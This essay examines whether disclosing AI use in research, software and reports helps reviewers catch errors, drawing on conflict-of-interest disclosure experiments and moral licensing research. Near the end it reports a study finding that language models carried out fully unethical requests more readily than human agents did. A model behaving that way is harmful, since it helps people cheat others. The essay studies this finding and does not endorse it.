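# Whether disclosing AI use in professional work improves oversight

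## What disclosing AI use is meant to achieve and how to test it

An AI disclosure is a statement by the producer of a piece of work telling others that artificial intelligence helped make it. The AI is now nearly always a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which writes text and code on request. Some disclosures are AI-use statements, which are sentences or sections inside the work, such as a line in a paper's acknowledgements that names the tool and the task. Others are AI labels, which are short marks attached to text or code. Journals, courts, newsrooms, software projects and clients now ask professionals for one or the other.

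Scientific publishing has many written rules on disclosing AI use. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells people who use AI to state which tool they used and for what purpose. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. They also found that most of those conferences borrow their policies from four large societies, none of which tells authors what details to give. The US National Science Foundation encourages grant applicants to mention AI use in their project descriptions, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*. In software, contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the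 Linux operating system, are supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line to changes that AI helped to write, according to the project's *AI Coding Assistants*.

Many of these requests are based on the assumption that people check a piece of work better when they know AI was used in it. If that is right, disclosure improves oversight, meaning checking by someone other than the author that finds errors and either gets them corrected or leads to the work's rejection. The assumption is plausible and testable, but it can fail at more points than the rules account for.

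### Why anyone asks

Disclosure could help reviewers with limited time decide what to check most closely. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* says that tools can increase the volume of proposed changes while reviewers' time remains scarce, so contributors who generate a change automatically should expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of it they generated. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, has a similar rule, which contributors can meet with one sentence in the description of a proposed change. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) says the aim is to let reviewers "apply appropriate scrutiny". Avi Staiman, who runs a language service for researchers, writes in the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that publishers likewise hoped authors would declare their uses of AI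 and that editors and peer reviewers would then judge whether those uses were sound.

A commenter on *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (Fairless, 2026) objected that a checker has no reason to care about the tool if the author vouches for the result, and compared the demand for disclosure to asking writers whether they had used Word or a typewriter. Fairless replied by comparing AI to a calculator that makes random errors. If someone handed you 80 pages of its calculations, you would want to know about the calculator, because authors are supposed to check every line but many don't. Which comparison fits depends on how often AI-assisted work contains errors that its author has missed, and that varies from one kind of work to another.

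Editors and maintainers also want a person to be responsible for the work. An author who expects to answer for mistakes has a reason to look for them before release, and a reader who finds one afterwards knows whom to ask. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) adds that a disclosure leaves a record that investigators can use if a study later comes under suspicion. Kernel developers asked contributors to name the specific model for a similar reason. Corbet (2026) recalled on the kernel mailing list, in the thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, that they wanted to be able to trace affected changes if a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw, or if a court ruled against it in a copyright case. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove valuable.

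Authors are responsible for their work whether or not they disclose using AI. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) records the view that a general sentence accepting responsibility is redundant, because authors already accept it when they submit. A disclosure also doesn't show that anyone exercised that responsibility. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) gives the example of an author who writes "I used model X to suggest citations". That sentence doesn't show whether the author read the cited works or could defend the claims that rest on them. A certification, which is a separate signed statement that specified checks took place, addresses that gap more directly.

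Disclosure is also meant to assign credit fairly, so that authors are not praised for work a machine did. This is a respectable goal, but it is separate from finding errors, and a statement that assigns credit perfectly can still be useless to a checker. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, expect that AI's contribution to polishing prose will eventually deserve too little credit to mention, as happened long ago with word processors. But a checker needs to know about a tool for as long as it introduces errors that authors miss, no matter how common it becomes.

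These purposes call for different designs, and the people who write the rules have not settled which they are serving. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) report in *Research needs a shared standard for AI disclosure* that respondents to the first consultation on the global standard debated whether disclosure is chiefly about accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all three. The kernel developers' argument shows how the purpose affects where a disclosure should go. Christian Brauner, whom Pinchart (2026) quotes in the same thread, thought the label mostly signalled how intense a review would be, and asked why it should then sit in the project's permanent history. Pinchart wanted the information in the covering note, which reviewers see but which is not kept in the history. That suits reviewers, but someone trying to trace a faulty model's work three years later could not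 use the history to find it.

Hosseini and several co-authors of the 2025 paper once supported mandatory disclosure but changed their minds, at least for AI that only improves the grammar, style and readability of existing text. They argue that to help a reader evaluate specific claims, a disclosure would have to say which passages AI touched, with which system and which prompt, and that hardly anyone will write that. They expect authors to write a general statement that ChatGPT improved readability, which doesn't tell readers what to check. They would replace this statement with an optional checkbox, hidden until publication so that it cannot bias reviewers against people writing in a second language. Hiding it also means that reviewers cannot use it when they assess the paper. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* instead proposes full disclosure to editors in every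 case, and disclosure to readers in proportion to the risk that AI affected the scientific content.

Weaver, McNeice and colleagues come closest to writing the checking purpose into a rule. Under their draft test, authors would disclose AI use if a peer in the discipline would reasonably need to know about it to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. The test generally exempts spellchecking and polishing, but it covers an analysis plan that a model drafted, even if a researcher later verified it.

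### From a disclosure to a caught error

Governments have relied on disclosure for decades, and researchers who study regulation have learned to be suspicious of it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) contrasts two American cases. From 1997, Los Angeles County made restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners shifted towards restaurants with better grades, kitchens became cleaner and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. State rules on disclosing medical errors did much less, because errors were hard to define and verify, the records were scattered, and most patients ignored the report cards and kept asking their doctors and relatives. Fung and colleagues conclude that a disclosure rule works only through a long chain of events. In their terms, a rule has effects if people change what they do, but it is effective only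 if that change serves the rule's purpose.

For AI disclosure and oversight, the chain has these steps:

1. The author discloses truthfully.
2. The reader notices the disclosure.
3. The reader understands what it implies for this piece of work.
4. The reader checks differently because of it.
5. The different checking catches more errors.
6. The author does not become less careful as a result of disclosing.

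All of them must hold. If each of the first five held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This estimate doesn't include the chance that the author changes.

Getting researchers to disclose AI use truthfully is already difficult. Staiman puts fear of an editor or reviewer who dislikes AI at the top of a list of reasons researchers keep quiet, and around a third of researchers in a 2026 survey cited by Weaver, Seghers and colleagues had never disclosed AI use when publishing. Readers can therefore infer little from a missing disclosure. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues list four things it can currently mean: the authors used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, used it substantially and chose not to say so, or never considered the question. Readers who assume an unlabelled paper was produced without AI will be wrong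 an unknown share of the time.

Self-reports can overstate how many readers notice a disclosure. At a workshop summarised in the US Federal Trade Commission's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), Mariea Grubbs Hoy described a study of a risk notice in an advertisement for allergy medicine. Eighty percent of participants said they had read at least half of the notice, but eye tracking showed that most had not read it. Timing also affected recall in another study at the workshop, where people who saw an app's privacy notice before downloading the app remembered it worse than people who saw it after installing. Readers who notice a disclosure when it is new may also stop noticing it once it appears on everything, as AI-use statements are likely to.

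To understand a disclosure, a reader has to get from "We used a language model for the literature review" to "The references may be wrong, so I should check a few of them". Readers can also infer too much. Elizabeth Howlett told the same workshop about a "health halo", in which shoppers see an icon for low sodium and conclude that the food is low in fat too. An AI disclosure may similarly lead readers to assume that researchers who are candid about using AI follow good practice in general. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* gives reason to doubt that assumption. It found that papers with an AI disclosure did not reliably share their code or data, even when the disclosure named the tool and described its purpose.

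The next two steps, checking differently and catching more errors, are easy to confuse. A reviewer may spend an extra twenty minutes checking the prose of a labelled report when the mistake is in a spreadsheet. Extra effort helps only if the reviewer has the skill and access to find the kind of error that AI introduced. The kernel guidelines at least name some concrete actions, such as asking for extra testing or requiring the submitter to explain the code in more detail. They also permit maintainers to give generated work a lower priority or reject it outright, neither of which involves checking it more closely.

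The most surprising evidence from older disclosure rules concerns their effect on the people who disclose. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed the research in *Disclosure* and concluded that disclosure often has little effect on its recipients but changes the behaviour of those who disclose, for better or worse. It can improve behaviour through what they call the "telltale heart effect", in which people who have to reveal something clean it up first. It can worsen behaviour through moral licensing, in which people feel freer to behave badly once they have been open. Both could happen with AI. An author who must describe how a model contributed may look again at what it produced, which would improve the work even if no reader ever saw the statement. Another may feel that labelling the work makes checking it the reviewer's job. Kubernetes maintainers evidently worry about this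 second response, since Kubernetes' *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy* tells contributors not to leave the first review of AI-generated changes to the reviewers.

### Four responses, and why trust is a poor guide to them

Readers can respond to a disclosure in four ways that matter for oversight. The hoped-for response is fitting scrutiny, which means checking the work (spending time, opening sources, running tests) where the disclosed use makes errors likely. This can mean less checking as well as more, since a statement that AI only corrected the grammar gives no reason to re-run the statistics. Indifference means treating the work as if there were no disclosure. A disclosure penalty is a lower rating of identical work, or of its author, because the author disclosed AI use. Over-trust means relying on a work more than its quality warrants, for instance because the disclosure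 seems honest or adds that a human checked everything. One reader can show more than one of these responses, for example by thinking less of an author and checking nothing.

The penalty and over-trust are changes in opinion, which are much easier to measure than checking. An experimenter can show people a paragraph with or without a label and ask them to rate it from one to seven. But research on how people use AI advice gives little support for the idea that lower trust improves oversight by making readers look harder. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring trust, an attitude, separately from reliance, a behaviour, since people may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI bad at mathematics but kept using it, one of them because nothing else was available at two in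 the morning.

Disclosure may lower trust without leading people to check more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that the studies it reviews do not directly test whether trust reduces verification in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that people may check as a matter of routine, whatever they feel about the source. Auditors, for example, check invoices even when the client is honest. It is just as ordinary for an editor who dislikes AI to see the declaration and lower a manuscript's score without checking any of its references, which leaves any fabricated citation in place.

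Signals that seem to help people check work can also lead them to skip checking it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises research indicating that access to sources may help people spot a chatbot's wrong answers. However, citations can raise trust even when they support the answer weakly. A statement that the authors reviewed all AI output could likewise lead readers to trust the work without checking it.

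A convincing test of disclosure would therefore give readers identical work containing known errors, disclose the AI use to a random half of the readers, record what each reader opens and runs, and count the errors each one finds. A separate experiment would have to randomly assign authors to disclose or not, and count the errors they leave in. Ratings of trust can supplement these measures but not replace them. Editors could gather some of the evidence during their normal work. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, an interview study with editors of health education journals, advises editors to track how disclosures influence peer review.

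### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much disclosure could help if everything went well. An office receives 100 reports. AI helped to write 40 of them, and 8 of those (20%) contain an error. Of the 60 written without AI, 6 (10%) contain an error, for a total of 14 errors. A thorough check catches 80% of errors, and a quick check catches 30%. The office has time to check 40 reports thoroughly and checks the remaining 60 quickly.

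Without labels, the thorough checks fall at random, so each error has a 40% chance of a thorough check and a 60% chance of a quick one. The chance of catching it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the office catches 14 × 0.5 = 7 errors.

If every AI user discloses, all 40 thorough checks go to the AI-assisted reports. Those checks catch 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 errors, and the quick checks on the remaining reports catch 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, for a total of 8.2.

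If only one AI user in four discloses, 10 reports are labelled. They contain 2 errors, and thorough checks catch 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 of them. The office assigns the remaining 30 thorough checks at random among the 90 unlabelled reports, which contain 12 errors. Each of those errors has a one in three chance of being in a thoroughly checked report, so the office catches 12 × (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.3) = 5.6. The total is 7.2, which means five-sixths of the gain from full disclosure is lost.

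Even that figure assumes that the people who disclose are typical AI users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that voluntary disclosure suffers from adverse selection, the economist's term for a market in which people with something to hide take part without revealing it. Suppose the 10 disclosers are the careful ones, with 1 error between them instead of 2, and the other 7 AI errors are in unlabelled reports. The office then catches 1 × 0.8 + 13 × (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.3) ≈ 6.9 errors, slightly fewer than with no labels at all, because the labels direct thorough checks to safer reports.

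Over-trust does more damage. If all 40 AI users disclose and add that a human checked the work, and this persuades the office to give their reports only a quick check, the office catches 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 errors in those reports. It then gives 40 of the other 60 reports a thorough check and the remaining 20 a quick one, catching 6 × (2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 3.8 errors. The total is 6.2.

The gain from labels also depends on AI-assisted work having a higher error rate. If both groups err at 14%, the total is still 14 errors, with 5.6 in the AI-assisted reports and 8.4 in the others. Full disclosure then catches 5.6 × 0.8 + 8.4 × 0.3 = 7 errors, the same as no labels, even though the disclosure is true and everyone has read it and acted on it. It doesn't help because the AI-assisted reports are no more likely to contain errors than the others.

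If disclosing AI use makes authors more careless, the office will catch more errors simply because there are more to catch, so the test should count the errors it misses. Without labels, it misses 14 − 7 = 7. With full disclosure and an error rate of *r* in the 40 AI-assisted reports, thorough checks miss 20% of the 40*r* errors, or 8*r*, and quick checks miss 70% of the 6 errors in the other reports, or 4.2. The number missed is the same with and without disclosure when 8*r* + 4.2 = 7, which gives *r* = 0.35. Once the error rate in AI-assisted reports has risen from 20% to 35%, disclosure no longer reduces the number of missed errors, although the office now catches 13 errors instead of 7 and may well think the policy is a success.

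| Situation | Errors present | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 14 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| All AI users disclose | 14 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| One AI user in four discloses | 14 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| One in four discloses, the careful ones | 14 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| All disclose, readers over-trust | 14 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| All disclose, both groups err at 14% | 14 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| All disclose, AI error rate rises to 35% | 20 | 13.0 | 7.0 |

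More thorough checking can achieve the same improvement without labels. Upgrading one randomly chosen report from a quick check to a thorough one catches 0.14 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.07 more errors on average. Perfect disclosure catches 1.2 more errors here, which is equivalent to about 17 such upgrades. If one in four AI users disclosed, the gain would be equivalent to about three.

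## Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

As the worked example showed, disclosure stops reducing missed errors if it makes authors careless enough. Psychologists have studied whether people behave worse after disclosing something, mostly using advisers with a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a personal interest, often financial, that competes with a professional's duty to the person they advise. For example, a doctor might recommend a drug while taking consulting fees from its manufacturer. Regulators usually respond by requiring the doctor to disclose the fees.

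### The coin jars

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure as a remedy for conflicts of interest by asking students to guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full procedure and results.

The 147 participants were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, and each played either an adviser or an estimator. In each of six rounds, advisers examined a jar closely and wrote a suggested value on a form. They knew that the jar held between $10 and $30. The experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator, who read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote down a guess. Nobody knew who their partner was.

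Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they missed by more than $5. Advisers worked under one of three payment conditions:

- **Aligned pay.** The adviser earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and the estimator knew this.
- **Undisclosed conflict.** The adviser earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimator did not know this.
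- **Disclosed conflict.** The adviser had the same incentive to push guesses up, but a note in large bold type under the suggestion informed the estimator of it.

All advisers also recorded a private estimate of each jar's value and earned a bonus if it was accurate. This let the researchers compare what advisers believed with what they recommended.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a difference between the two conflict conditions at least as large as the one observed if disclosure had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when this probability is below 0.05.

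| Average per round | Aligned pay | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 | p = 0.71 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 | p < 0.05 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 | p = 0.19 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 | p < 0.01 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 | p = 0.052 |
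| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 | p = 0.07 |

Advisers in both conflict conditions privately thought the jars held about $17. On average, they added $3.32 to their own estimates when the conflict was not disclosed to estimators and $7.10 when it was. Estimators who knew about the conflict strayed further from the advice, by $7.64 instead of $5.17, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.11) and was too small to offset a $4 rise in the advice. Estimators' errors were significantly larger with disclosure. Their loss of earnings and the advisers' gain both fell just short of significance.

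The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, even though the typical individual guess was further off than in any other condition. This was partly because students tended to undervalue the jars. Even advisers with aligned pay, who had no reason to mislead anyone, suggested $1.68 too little. Inflated advice could therefore be closer to the truth by accident, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could become less accurate. To account for this, Cain recalculated the earnings as if each jar had held what the advisers with aligned pay believed it held. By this measure, disclosure significantly reduced estimators' earnings, from $1.89 to $1.42 a round, and significantly raised advisers' earnings. The two conflict conditions had only 43 advisers in total.

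In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) switched to a task that people are better at judging. Cain describes a version with 261 participants, in which estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. Advisers also had tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose their incentives wrote the disclosure by hand.

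Disclosure made no difference to the advice of advisers whose pay depended on accuracy, who had nothing to gain from distorting it. They suggested $204,331 on average without disclosure and $204,640 with it. Advisers with a conflict of interest exceeded their private estimates by $31,351 when they did not disclose it and by $51,562 when they did. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, and this time discounting generally moved them towards the right answer, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators earned significantly less with disclosure, $0.87 per house instead of $1.37.

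### Why a warning can make advice worse

The researchers proposed two explanations. The first is moral licensing, in which advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The second is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect a warned listener to discount it.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) admit in *The Limits of Transparency* that strategic exaggeration may not make much logical sense, especially for an adviser with no self-restraint. Someone who could gain by exaggerating more would already have done so before the disclosure. Both explanations therefore best fit advisers who had been holding back, as most professionals probably do.

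Two follow-up studies in the 2011 paper tried to separate the explanations. In one, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group toned it down, expecting that a warned listener would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. In the other, participants judged misleading someone with biased advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues count this as strong evidence for moral licensing, but judgments about what is excusable don't establish that advisers gave worse advice because they felt excused.

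Estimators also have trouble using a warning. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up, and others learned that the person was trying to push them down. A third group learned that the number was random, and a fourth received only a vague warning. The suggestion pulled answers strongly in its direction, and the type of warning made no significant difference. A reader who learns that a model drafted a summary may have the same difficulty, because the warning gives them a reason to doubt the summary but no other account of what the source says.

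In another of the 2011 studies, people gave a conflicted adviser's advice less weight when they also received advice from an unconflicted adviser. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that the second opinion seemed to help only when people received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated and extended the coin-jar experiment and found that people did better under a disclosure rule if they could also consult an unbiased adviser. Disclosure appeared to help when advisers knew little more than the people they advised, and to do harm when they knew much more. It could also hurt people by leading them to discount good advice in the majority of cases where a conflicted adviser's advice was in fact unbiased. AI disclosures could likewise lead people to discount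 good work, because much of the work that carries them will contain no serious error.

### Following advice that one trusts less

Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a chooser they did not know. The chooser had to pick one of two lists of small prizes, such as gift cards and chocolate bars, and would roll a die for a prize from that list. List A was better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. The adviser recommended a list in writing, then watched the chooser decide. Advisers with a conflict got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked list B. Some of them had to disclose this to the chooser in writing, and others had to keep it secret.

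Most conflicted advisers recommended list B. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, 52% of choosers (53% in the full paper) followed that bad advice when the conflict was not disclosed, and 81% did when it was. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. But they also felt more uncomfortable turning the adviser down, because once both people knew what the adviser stood to gain, the disclosure worked like a request for a favour.

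The effect persisted in a second experiment with larger prizes, including a top prize of a $50 voucher, where 36% of choosers followed the advice without disclosure and 82% did with it. In a third experiment, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when the researchers disclosed it privately and asked them not to mention it. Choosers were also less likely to follow bad advice when they could decide in private or had time to reconsider.

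Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found a related source of pressure in *Insinuation Anxiety*: after an adviser discloses a conflict, people worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias. The worry persisted whether the disclosure was required by law or voluntary, and whether the conflict was large or small.

An anonymous peer reviewer should feel little of this pressure, and a later section describes a trial of conflict declarations with real reviewers. A junior employee may feel much more. If a manager hands over a report and says that Claude helped write it but everything has been checked, an employee who asks to see the sources implies that the manager is careless or lying. Sending the disclosure separately, or letting someone else check the report in private, might make it easier to ask.

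Disclosure did not significantly worsen the advisers' recommendations. Without it, 77% recommended list B, compared with 88% with it (p = 0.18), and the gap was smaller in the second experiment. But advisers who disclosed rated their own advice as more honest (3.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42), although it was no better. Among advisers whose choosers picked list B and who could take a roll themselves, 62% of those who had disclosed chose the better list for themselves, compared with 33% of those who had not. This difference was not significant in the second experiment. Sah and colleagues think that advisers who had not disclosed were trying to persuade themselves that list B was a reasonable recommendation, while those who had disclosed felt no need to. Authors who declare their AI use could similarly feel more honest about work that they have checked no more carefully.

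### When disclosure improves advice

In 2019, Sunita Sah directly replicated the house-price study of Cain and colleagues and again found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they disclosed it. The evidence that disclosure harmed the estimators, who received the advice, was weaker. Sah found little or no effect on their guesses, accuracy or discounting, and the loss of earnings appeared in a meta-analysis that combined the replication with the original study. Sah also changed the procedure slightly for estimators and had written several papers on disclosure with two of the original authors. The replication makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it provides little evidence about whether the same thing happens outside this kind of guessing game.

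Other experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on what advisers think their role requires. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019), disclosure tended to make advice more biased when ordinary participants played financial advisers, in a setting where people expect self-interest, and less biased when they played medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, whose norms often emphasise putting clients first, disclosure typically reduced bias. Sah's explanation is that having to disclose a conflict reminds advisers of their profession's norms, whatever those are.

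A separate experiment on financial advice found neither moral licensing nor strategic exaggeration. Disclosing the conflict hurt the advisers but not their clients. The experiment involved only 54 advisers, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but the original coin-jar experiment was no larger.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious when an adviser is lying. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers that the true value lay within a very narrow range. Many advisers went outside it, and feedback after each round exposed them. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that the option they had an incentive to recommend was clearly worse, while the financial advisers had more room to believe in their advice. Cain and Banker argue that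 this makes it hard to tell whether medical norms reduced the bias or the medical advisers just had no excuse for biased advice. They accept that, where Sah removed this difference, disclosure reduced deliberate lying when medical norms applied. They do not accept that it reduced unintended bias, which they consider more common among doctors.

Cain worked on the original experiments and so has a stake in this argument, but the objection is a good one. In the coin-jar study, an adviser who suggested $24 for a jar worth $18 could claim it was an honest mistake. Many real advisers can make the same claim, and for many it would be true.

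The strongest evidence for disclosure comes from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), in which advisers could avoid the conflict altogether. The experiments used a grid of 900 dots, some filled in. Advisers knew how many were filled, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within ten.

In the first experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict, and disclosure again backfired. They exaggerated the number of dots by an average of 92 when they had to disclose the conflict, compared with 29 when they did not. In the second, advisers could choose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and one that rewarded overestimates. The share who chose the payment for overestimates was 63% when estimators would not learn of the choice and 33% when they would. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62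 dots to 8, and the share of estimators who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure in a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and about 24% when advisers could choose whether to disclose. Every adviser who rejected the conflict chose to say so. But the researchers told estimators whenever an adviser declined to disclose, so advisers could not stay silent unnoticed. The researchers also controlled the disclosures, so no adviser could take the conflicted payment and deny it.

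In the second experiment, disclosure did not significantly change the advice of people who had chosen to have a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may be less likely among people who choose a conflict, because they find it harder to feel that they have behaved well.

### How well moral licensing has held up

Moral licensing is also a general theory in psychology, and its reputation has suffered. A well-known early experiment by Monin and Miller (2001) found that people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were later more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Other researchers went on to report similar effects for green shopping, charity and cheating. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined this research and put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists would call fairly small. Published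 studies tended to find larger effects than unpublished ones.

That pattern is a warning sign of publication bias. If journals mostly accept positive results, small studies that found a large effect by luck get published and those that found nothing don't. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two statistical methods to correct for this. One gave an estimate of about zero (−0.05) and the other gave 0.18. They thought the first might be too low and the second too high. Among the large replications they list, two sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no licensing, while one with 3,134 participants found an effect of 0.15.

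In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated a random sample of licensing experiments that could run online, using two and a half times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, with people who had behaved well going on to behave well again, and 72% showed no effect.

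The failures may be partly due to the online setting. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) analysed 115 experiments and, after correcting for publication bias, found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when somebody observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. If this is right, people behave worse after a good deed mainly when they have an audience that already thinks well of them. However, the observed and unobserved participants were in different experiments, which could differ in other ways.

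The problems with the theory of moral licensing mainly affect the explanation for why advisers with an unavoidable conflict often give worse advice after disclosing it. They don't overturn the finding itself, which comes from experiments with advisers and has been reproduced in estimation tasks involving coins, houses and dots. The term "moral licensing" also covers more than one idea. In the general theory, a good deed earns a person credit that excuses some bad behavior. Loewenstein and colleagues add that a person who has been warned of bias should expect it and look out for it. An adviser could use that excuse without feeling especially virtuous, and most replications of the general theory don't test anything like it.

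### Carrying the results over to AI use

Using AI is not a conflict of interest. The advisers in these experiments earned money by making other people guess wrong, whereas an author who uses a language model usually gains nothing from its errors and would prefer that it made none. The author does gain time by skipping checks. Not checking forty references against their sources might save an afternoon, whether or not the references are right.

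The situations are still similar in some important ways. The author knows more than the reader about how the work was produced, and has a selfish reason to do less than the reader would want. Disclosure also gives the author the same excuse it gives a conflicted adviser, because the reader has been warned and can check the references too. This part of moral licensing carries over more easily than strategic exaggeration. Authors could exaggerate strategically, for example by overstating how thoroughly they reviewed the model's output because they expect readers to mark AI-assisted work down, but that would distort the disclosure more than the work.

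None of the experiments described so far measured how carefully people checked their work after disclosing AI use, so they can only suggest what might happen. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) studied a related question, how people judge the sender of a message that carries an AI label. Participants imagined that a neighbourhood event had gone badly and read a message from a friend called John, who either apologised or blamed them. Some saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of it. When they saw the label, participants took an apology as weaker evidence that John was warm, and blame as weaker evidence that he was cold. In a second study, labels lowered ratings of the sender's warmth when the sender gave thanks or apologised, but not when the sender boasted or blamed someone.

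If readers also treat an error in a labelled report as weaker evidence about its author, disclosing AI use would reduce the harm to the author when an error is found. That assumption is very uncertain, because the study measured impressions of a friend's character, not responsibility for professional mistakes. A client who has paid for a report may well be angrier to learn that its errors came from a chatbot.

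Disclosure could make authors less careful by reducing the blame they face for errors, but closer scrutiny from readers could offset this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a draft has a 20% chance of containing an error, readers have a 30% chance of finding it, and getting caught is as bad for the author as losing ten hours of work. Skipping a final check then carries an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 hours, so a half-hour check that would find the error is worth doing. If disclosure reduces the blame by a third and readers look no harder, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 hours and a purely selfish author skips the check. If disclosure also doubles the readers' chance of finding the error, the expected penalty rises to 0.8 hours and the check is worthwhile again. How careful authors are after disclosing may therefore depend on whether they expect readers to look harder, and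 authors will learn over time whether readers do.

Research on delegation suggests that AI can also make it easier to behave badly without quite deciding to. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people hand tasks to a machine when cheating would pay. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people sought cheating more often when they could get it without telling the machine what to do, either by choosing its training examples or by setting it a broad goal, whether or not they had a choice about delegating. When people gave written instructions, they did not always ask language models for more cheating than they asked of human agents, but Köbis and colleagues found that the models were far more likely than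 the human agents to carry out fully unethical requests.

These experiments were about deliberate gain and did not involve disclosure, so they don't show that AI users become careless. But they fit Cain and Banker's point about deniability. An author who asks a model for "a literature review supporting this argument" and doesn't read the sources never has to decide to misrepresent anyone. If the review is slanted, the author can honestly say they didn't intend that.

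If AI disclosure works like conflict disclosure, it should make authors most careless about errors that are easy to excuse. A summary that overstates a study's findings is easier to pass off as a difference of judgement than a reference to a paper that does not exist. Invented references are also easy to check, so authors who have disclosed AI use still have a strong reason to look for them. Overstated summaries should therefore increase more than invented references. An experiment on authors should plant both kinds of error in the drafts, because one that counted only invented references might find no harm even if overstated summaries had increased.

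Professional norms could have the opposite effect. Sah's results imply that a required statement might make authors more careful in professions where everyone expects them to verify their work, by reminding them of that duty. In an office where everyone treats the model's first draft as good enough, the statement might remind them of that norm instead.

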